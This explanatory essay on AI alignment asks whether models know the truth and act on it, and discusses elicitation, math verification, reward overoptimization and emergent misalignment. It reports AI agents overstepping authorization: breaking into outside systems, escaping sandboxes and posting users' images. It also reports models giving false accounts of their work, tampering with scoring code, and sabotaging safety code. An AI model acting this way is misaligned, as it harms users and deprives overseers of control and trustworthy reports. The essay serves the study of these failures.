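| Model's verdict | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | the larger of 1 and *s* | *s* |
| "Incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

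In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If the values were spread evenly, agreeing with a wrong sum earned 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so the reward would not have favored corrections in a model without access to *s*. Afterwards the researchers set the label to zero suggestibility, a value not used in training.

Models trained with accurate labels accepted 21.6 percent of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9 percent for models without labels. Their overall accuracy was 73.8 percent, compared with 51.5 percent. Results varied widely among the nine copies Harris and colleagues trained, which differed only in their random seed (the random numbers used in training). Six learned to follow the label, and three kept agreeing with users much as the original model had. If those three accepted about 47 percent of wrong sums, as the original model did, the other six accepted about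 9 percent on average.

Anyone can check a sum, so it is easy to tell which six of the nine copies worked. If nobody could answer the question, a developer would have no direct way to choose among the nine models, although a test on easy questions would at least expose copies that ignore the label. The experiment was also easier than the problem that motivates it, because correcting the user already earned more reward than agreeing whenever *s* was below 1. The final label therefore extended a pattern that training had rewarded. The model never had to generalize from judges who always reward a falsehood to one who rewards the truth.

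The method also relies on people being able to describe what is wrong with their judgement. They can do this for suggestibility or political slant, but not for a blind spot that nobody knows about. The model could also interpret "a reviewer who misses nothing" as the most careful human reviewer, in which case it would still be a human simulator.

### Mathematics that outruns its reviewers

In mathematics, a model's output now exceeds what people can check. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts that an internal model wrote on 372 open problems or groups of related problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that each result took, on average, about three hours of computation on OpenAI's most expensive chat service.

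*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of these results came with a complete proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A small, trusted program verifies every step of a Lean proof, so a person who can't follow the proof can still learn that it is valid. The rest of the results depend on readers for now. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), most mathematics written by models has no such check by a program.

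Problems appeared within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on that scale normal for frontier mathematics. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the sign error in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

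Reviewers have since worked through only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

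In late November a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was still awaiting verification. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that number theorist Dongryul Kim had found the result useful in his own work but doubted that anyone understood the proof. On 26 October OpenAI had also claimed a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company withheld the text while five physicists decided what to do with it.

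Other AI systems can help with the reading. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a tool in which one agent flags possible errors and another tests whether they are real. Liu's team ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them that OpenAI's internal model had missed. In a different paper, the tool found an error after three leading AI systems had found none in 12 rounds of review. So a clean report from several strong models is weak evidence that a proof is correct. However, Liu helped build the tool and chose which cases to present.

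One thing people still have to check about a Lean proof is whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians meant. Nobody had confirmed this for OpenAI's results when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. Mistakes in formal statements are common. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) notes that one public collection of 3,604 statements had already needed 511 corrections. The dataset's own 50 statements were written by hand and reviewed, but AI audits still found mistakes in 11 of them.

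The second is whether the written explanation matches the proof that the machine checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true claim about *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 with a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted it, though the original proof was still wrong.

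They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which the company released in September. At one point the paper states a bound that uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem uses five and so proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean proof does not show that the written proof is correct, not that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI has replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

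This distinction matters for elicitation because a formal check can prove a conclusion true without showing that the model's explanation of it is accurate. For the million-line program, a formal check can't establish even the conclusion. A machine can check a proof against a theorem's precise statement, but nobody has a complete formal definition of a backdoor, since the dangerous ones may be of a kind no one has described.

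The unverified manuscripts make a good experiment possible, because many of them will eventually get a machine-checked proof or a refutation. Developers could ask the model now how confident it is in each one, seal the answers, and compare them with the results later. High confidence in proofs that turned out to be wrong would suggest that the model either missed the errors or detected them without reporting them. A probe that flagged the same proofs in advance would support the second explanation. The test's main weakness is that the easiest manuscripts will probably be settled first, and a model that is candid about those might not be candid about the ones nobody ever checks.

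## From knowing to acting

The elicitation argument needs its fourth premise, that the model acts on what it knows, even if the model answers truthfully whenever someone asks. Human values are a good place to test this premise because people can check a model's knowledge of them, unlike its knowledge of a proof nobody understands. GPT-4 could judge ordinary moral questions fairly well in 2023, but alignment researchers disagree about how much that shows.

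### The dispute over Barnett's post

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett wrote that GPT-4 should make Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger think alignment is easier than they had expected. The three were prominent pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long argued that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, but doesn't specify that she should still be alive and unhurt.

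Barnett thinks MIRI expected two separate problems to be hard. The first was value identification, which he defines as producing a function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The second was getting an AI to care about maximising that function. He claims that GPT-4 was close to solving the first. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, but people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get a usable answer. They could soon use a more capable model's answers as the function.

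Barnett supports this with MIRI's own writing. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room because its objective leaves out other things Mickey cares about. Barnett didn't expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at such a task.

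His claim is narrower than many readers took it to be. He agrees that MIRI never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them, or that anyone has solved how to make an AI care. He also asks only for judgement about as good as a human's, which avoids the question of whether superhuman judgement about values is a coherent target.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He was concerned about its preferences. In a preface he later added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he explains that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of the shortest complete description of them. This complexity matters to him because it determines how much information developers have to get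 into the AI's preferences. He wrote that having the same information in the AI's predictions helps only as much as smooth ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

Another commenter restated the disagreement in terms of information. In this version, the pessimist argues that human values are a small target that training will not hit by chance. Barnett replies that a very short program can now point to the target, because it only has to tell the AI to ask GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary. His reply applies the elicitation argument's second premise to values.

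A defender of MIRI objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short. Others thought the comparison was unfair because a stranger would be slower than the AI and know little about its situation, while a language model built into the AI could follow its whole train of thought. They are right that the model would give better advice, but a short pointer to that advice is enough only if the AI already does what the pointer indicates.

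The MIRI side also made concessions. Bensinger said that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language ability so early, and that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its developers were training for. Soares agreed that one possible argument, that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI, does not apply to language models. Yudkowsky considers the central place of language models a small reason for hope, outweighed by how opaque deep learning is. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares agree that human text makes human concepts more salient to an AI. They compare the benefit to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all Shakespeare's works. The monkeys are vastly more likely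 to succeed, but the task is still hopeless.

So Barnett and his critics agree that the fourth premise remains open.

### Whether training shapes goals as well as beliefs

MIRI's defenders expect good values to lag behind knowledge because, as one of them put it, reality "bites back" against false beliefs. A model that reasons badly about chemistry makes bad predictions, and the same flaw will probably hurt it in economics, so almost any demanding training helps to correct it. But a model can predict chemistry perfectly well without caring about human welfare.

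A critic replied that developers decide what training penalises. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalises bad conduct as much as false beliefs. Developers try to do roughly this with RLHF. The MIRI side answered with the example of an AI trained to maximise the number of diamonds in the universe. Suppose its actual goal is to calculate digits of pi, but it believes that making diamonds is the best way to do that, perhaps because its developers want diamonds. It earns the same scores as an AI whose actual goal is to make diamonds, so training doesn't favour either one. A truthful reporter and a human simulator can tie in the same way.

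The critic pointed out that feedback becomes finer as training goes on. For example, a model that has learned never to lie will lose reward when it refuses to tell a lie that would protect someone from a murderer, and so will learn a better rule. More varied examples eliminate more wrong goals, but they can't eliminate a goal that leads to good conduct in every example, as the wish for digits of pi does.

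Some commenters questioned whether anyone can distinguish a model that prefers something from one that only predicts that people prefer it. Vojta Kovarik avoided this difficulty by accepting that current language models care about people's preferences and asking whether powerful ones will do so robustly, including when developers optimise them much harder. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make a model that nobody can trick into dropping its safeguards, without relying on separate input and output filters. People can therefore test the fourth premise without first settling what it means for a model to care.

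### Training a policy on an elicited judge

Barnett's function suggests one way to turn knowledge into action. Developers elicit a judge of actions from one model and use it as the reward model for a second model, the policy. The assistants trained from label-free reward models show that this is practical. As with the vault's reporter, the danger is that a search for high scores also finds actions the judge wrongly scores highly.

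In an invented example, a coding model writes *n* versions of a program, and the owner runs the version that the judge scores highest. For 999 of every 1,000 versions, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and the judge scores it exactly right. The remaining version contains a kind of backdoor that the judge misses. It looks unusually elegant, so the judge gives it 11, but its true value is −50. The judge therefore scores 99.9 percent of versions correctly on average.

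| Versions written | Chance that the chosen one has the backdoor | Judge's average score for it | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 10.6 | −27.9 |

A little searching nearly doubles the true value, but more searching destroys it while the judge's scores keep rising. An owner who saw only the scores would conclude that the programs were getting better.

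Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The true score typically rose at first and then fell. When they chose the best of *n* answers, the true score followed the formula

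*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score is highest at *d* = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Larger reward models were more robust to this selection, which is encouraging for judges elicited from very capable models, but finding the peak requires the true scores.

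Developers can limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, or have people inspect its highest-scoring actions and retrain the judge on any mistakes. Inspection works only if somebody recognises the mistakes. An elicited judge may have an advantage here, since a judge and a policy built from the same base model start with the same knowledge. If the policy knows that it has planted a backdoor, the judge might know too. But they could also share a blind spot, in which case the search may find a backdoor that neither recognises.

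Even a judge that never makes a mistake may not be enough to train the intended behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end. The reward had been correct throughout training, but it was the same whether an agent had learned to get the coin or to go to the end of the level.

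The owner could keep the judge running and correct the policy whenever it goes wrong. This works if the policy's mistakes are small and recoverable. But if a policy behaved well until it had a chance to do something irreversible, the correction would come too late, because the judge would have had nothing to flag before then.

### Selecting a goal the model already represents

Developers could instead try to use the model's own concept of good conduct as its goal. John Wentworth described one version in his 2020 post on alignment by default. A learner trained without labels picks up a concept of human values because the concept helps it predict what people do. Developers then train the learner on an imperfect signal of good conduct. If reusing the concept is the easiest way to do well on that signal, the learner will reuse it. The signal can therefore contain many errors as long as it selects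 the right concept. Wentworth noted that a capable enough learner might instead model how people had produced the signal, much as a human simulator does.

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, groups several such proposals under the term "goals selected from learned knowledge." In these proposals, developers let a system learn by whatever method works best, stop training once it has formed good concepts, and choose one of those concepts as its goal. He compares this to teaching an alien about kindness. An alien shown many examples might settle on a related idea, such as charity. Someone who could read its mind could instead wait until it thought of kindness and tell it that this was the idea they meant.

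His three examples differ in where the selection takes place:

- Steven Byrnes proposes finding the internal activity that occurs when a system thinks about human flourishing, then setting the part of the system that values outcomes to give that activity a high value.
- Wentworth proposes finding the part of a model that searches for plans, if it has one, and replacing whatever it is searching for.
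- Developers of agents built on language models can simply write the goal in the prompt.

Byrnes calls his own plan mediocre, and Wentworth's depends on the model having a separate search process that researchers can find. The prompt is the only one of the three in everyday use. It relies on earlier training to make the model follow instructions, which is a large part of what the fourth premise is supposed to establish.

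Herd also warns that developers could choose the wrong concept, and that its meaning could drift if the system kept learning. They also have to stop training before the system is capable enough to resist. He therefore prefers a modest goal, such as doing what people mean and checking with them, over one like human flourishing that nobody could correct afterwards. He has since accepted that RLHF arguably selects goals from learned knowledge too, but less explicitly.

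In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. They found 11 internal channels that tracked the cheese's location, and by altering them they could partly steer the mouse to other places. This supports the idea that developers can change a system's goal without retraining it. But the control was incomplete even though a location in a maze is much simpler to specify than good conduct.

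Sceptics also doubt that a selected goal would be about the world. Yudkowsky has argued that no known method reliably makes a system care about things in its environment instead of signs of them, such as its inputs and rewards. Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* disagree about whether this is still true. One sceptic cites current models' tendency to pursue the appearance of success. An optimist replies that developers have made models less likely than earlier ones to delete all of a program's tests so that none fail, so developers evidently can shift a model's preferences towards real success.

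A coding model would stop deleting tests if it wanted working software, but also if it wanted approval and had learned that people notice missing tests. Similarly, the model in the code review could want a program without backdoors or just a report that mentions none. The sceptic leans towards expecting future systems to have preferences about the world, but says that nobody knows what current models want or has a reliable way to choose it.

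### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can easily select a whole pattern of conduct by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. None of the examples concerned ethics or AI. Afterwards the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and gave dangerous advice to people with ordinary problems. It gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

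In another version, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flaws in the code were not enough to cause the change. The change apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, who was secretly harming users in one case and helping with a lesson in the other.

Later work supports the view that fine-tuning had selected a character the model already represented. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that one internal feature was especially active in the misaligned models. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the feature made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also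 restored good behaviour.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in 2025 by training models as small as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice. They could get a model to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave normally only by penalising changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly in general, which was evidently easier to learn.

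This is good evidence for the elicitation argument's second premise. Six thousand pieces of code can't have taught GPT-4o what a villain would say about enslaving humanity, so the examples must have selected something it had learned in pretraining. The result also suggests that different kinds of good conduct are linked inside a model, so a few good examples might bring out much more good behaviour than they show. Yudkowsky wrote on X that he would not have predicted the result and that, for much the same reason, it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far.

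It is more worrying for the third and fourth premises. A developer who used such data because the code ran well would have selected a malicious character without meaning to. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in more realistic training (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks for reward, and then misbehaved in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research in about 12 percent of attempts. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

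The code review could go wrong in just this way. Suppose the model recognises backdoors that its human supervisor misses. Each time the supervisor labels one of those programs "safe", training rewards the model for not reporting a backdoor it has recognised. Given what the model knows, the data then closely resemble the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used. Besides teaching the model the supervisor's opinion, mistaken labels might therefore select the character of someone who knowingly lets backdoors through. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. MacDiarmid's result suggests the easy precaution of telling the model during training that the labels contain honest mistakes.

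The misaligned models in Betley's main experiment still gave normal answers most of the time, and the researchers mostly tested the models' answers to questions rather than their actions.

### Conduct outside authorization in 2026

A model working as an agent has to identify which actions its user has authorized, and then take only those. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The published accounts rely heavily on one Wall Street Journal report and Jain's remarks to that newspaper, so their agreement adds little evidence.

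In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, or used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also gave false accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* reports that the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

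In a possibly connected improvement, the model was less prone to stopping before a task is finished, which OpenAI calls model laziness. Jain said it is difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. A model trained to push through obstacles has to recognize that it should work around a failed download but not a missing permission.

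These accounts don't show whether the model knew where the limit was. They don't include the test instructions, so it is unclear whether the limits were stated or left for the model to infer. They also don't report what the model said when asked whether an action was allowed. Its false descriptions of its own work suggest that it had something to hide, but a model that keeps poor track of a long task could also describe its work falsely. The case counts against the fourth premise only if the model knew the limit. If it didn't, the failure lies in the first premise or in how OpenAI elicited the knowledge.

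Other incidents leave the same question open. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during training, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The restriction shows what OpenAI intended, but not whether the agent recognised it as a prohibition or treated it as one more technical fault.

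In June an OpenAI agent entered Australian government systems without authorization. Helsinki Times reports that OpenAI later apologised. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing websites. An agent might well do that without recognising that it was exposing anything private. After escaping a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. That is harder to explain as an oversight, though an agent told to attack systems as a test could have misjudged which systems the test included.

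The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Researchers can choose the instructions in a simulation and repeat the same situation, so they could also measure whether a model knows the limits of what it is authorized to do.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had earlier reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring code. METR's researchers did ask o3 whether the user would want this, and it answered no ten times out of ten. That is direct evidence against the fourth premise for o3 on those tasks. It doesn't show that o3 was using its knowledge of the user's wishes while it cheated, since the question itself may have elicited that knowledge.

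Developers could run the same check on authorization. Suppose they give an agent 100 tasks, each with one tempting action that the user hasn't authorized, and it takes 20 of those actions. They then show a fresh copy of the model each set of instructions and ask whether the action is allowed. If the copy is wrong about only five, the agent crossed at least 15 limits that the model can recognise when asked. Reading what the agent wrote in its reasoning when it acted would help show whether it had noticed the limit, provided it reported its reasoning honestly.

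Engadget reports that OpenAI plans to keep the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra, look for the cause of the problems, and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. This is sensible if the model already knows its limits and only needs to respect them. Rewarding accurate reporting requires a reliable record of what the agent did, such as a complete log of its actions. A grader who sees only the agent's own account would also reward it for learning which omissions go unnoticed.
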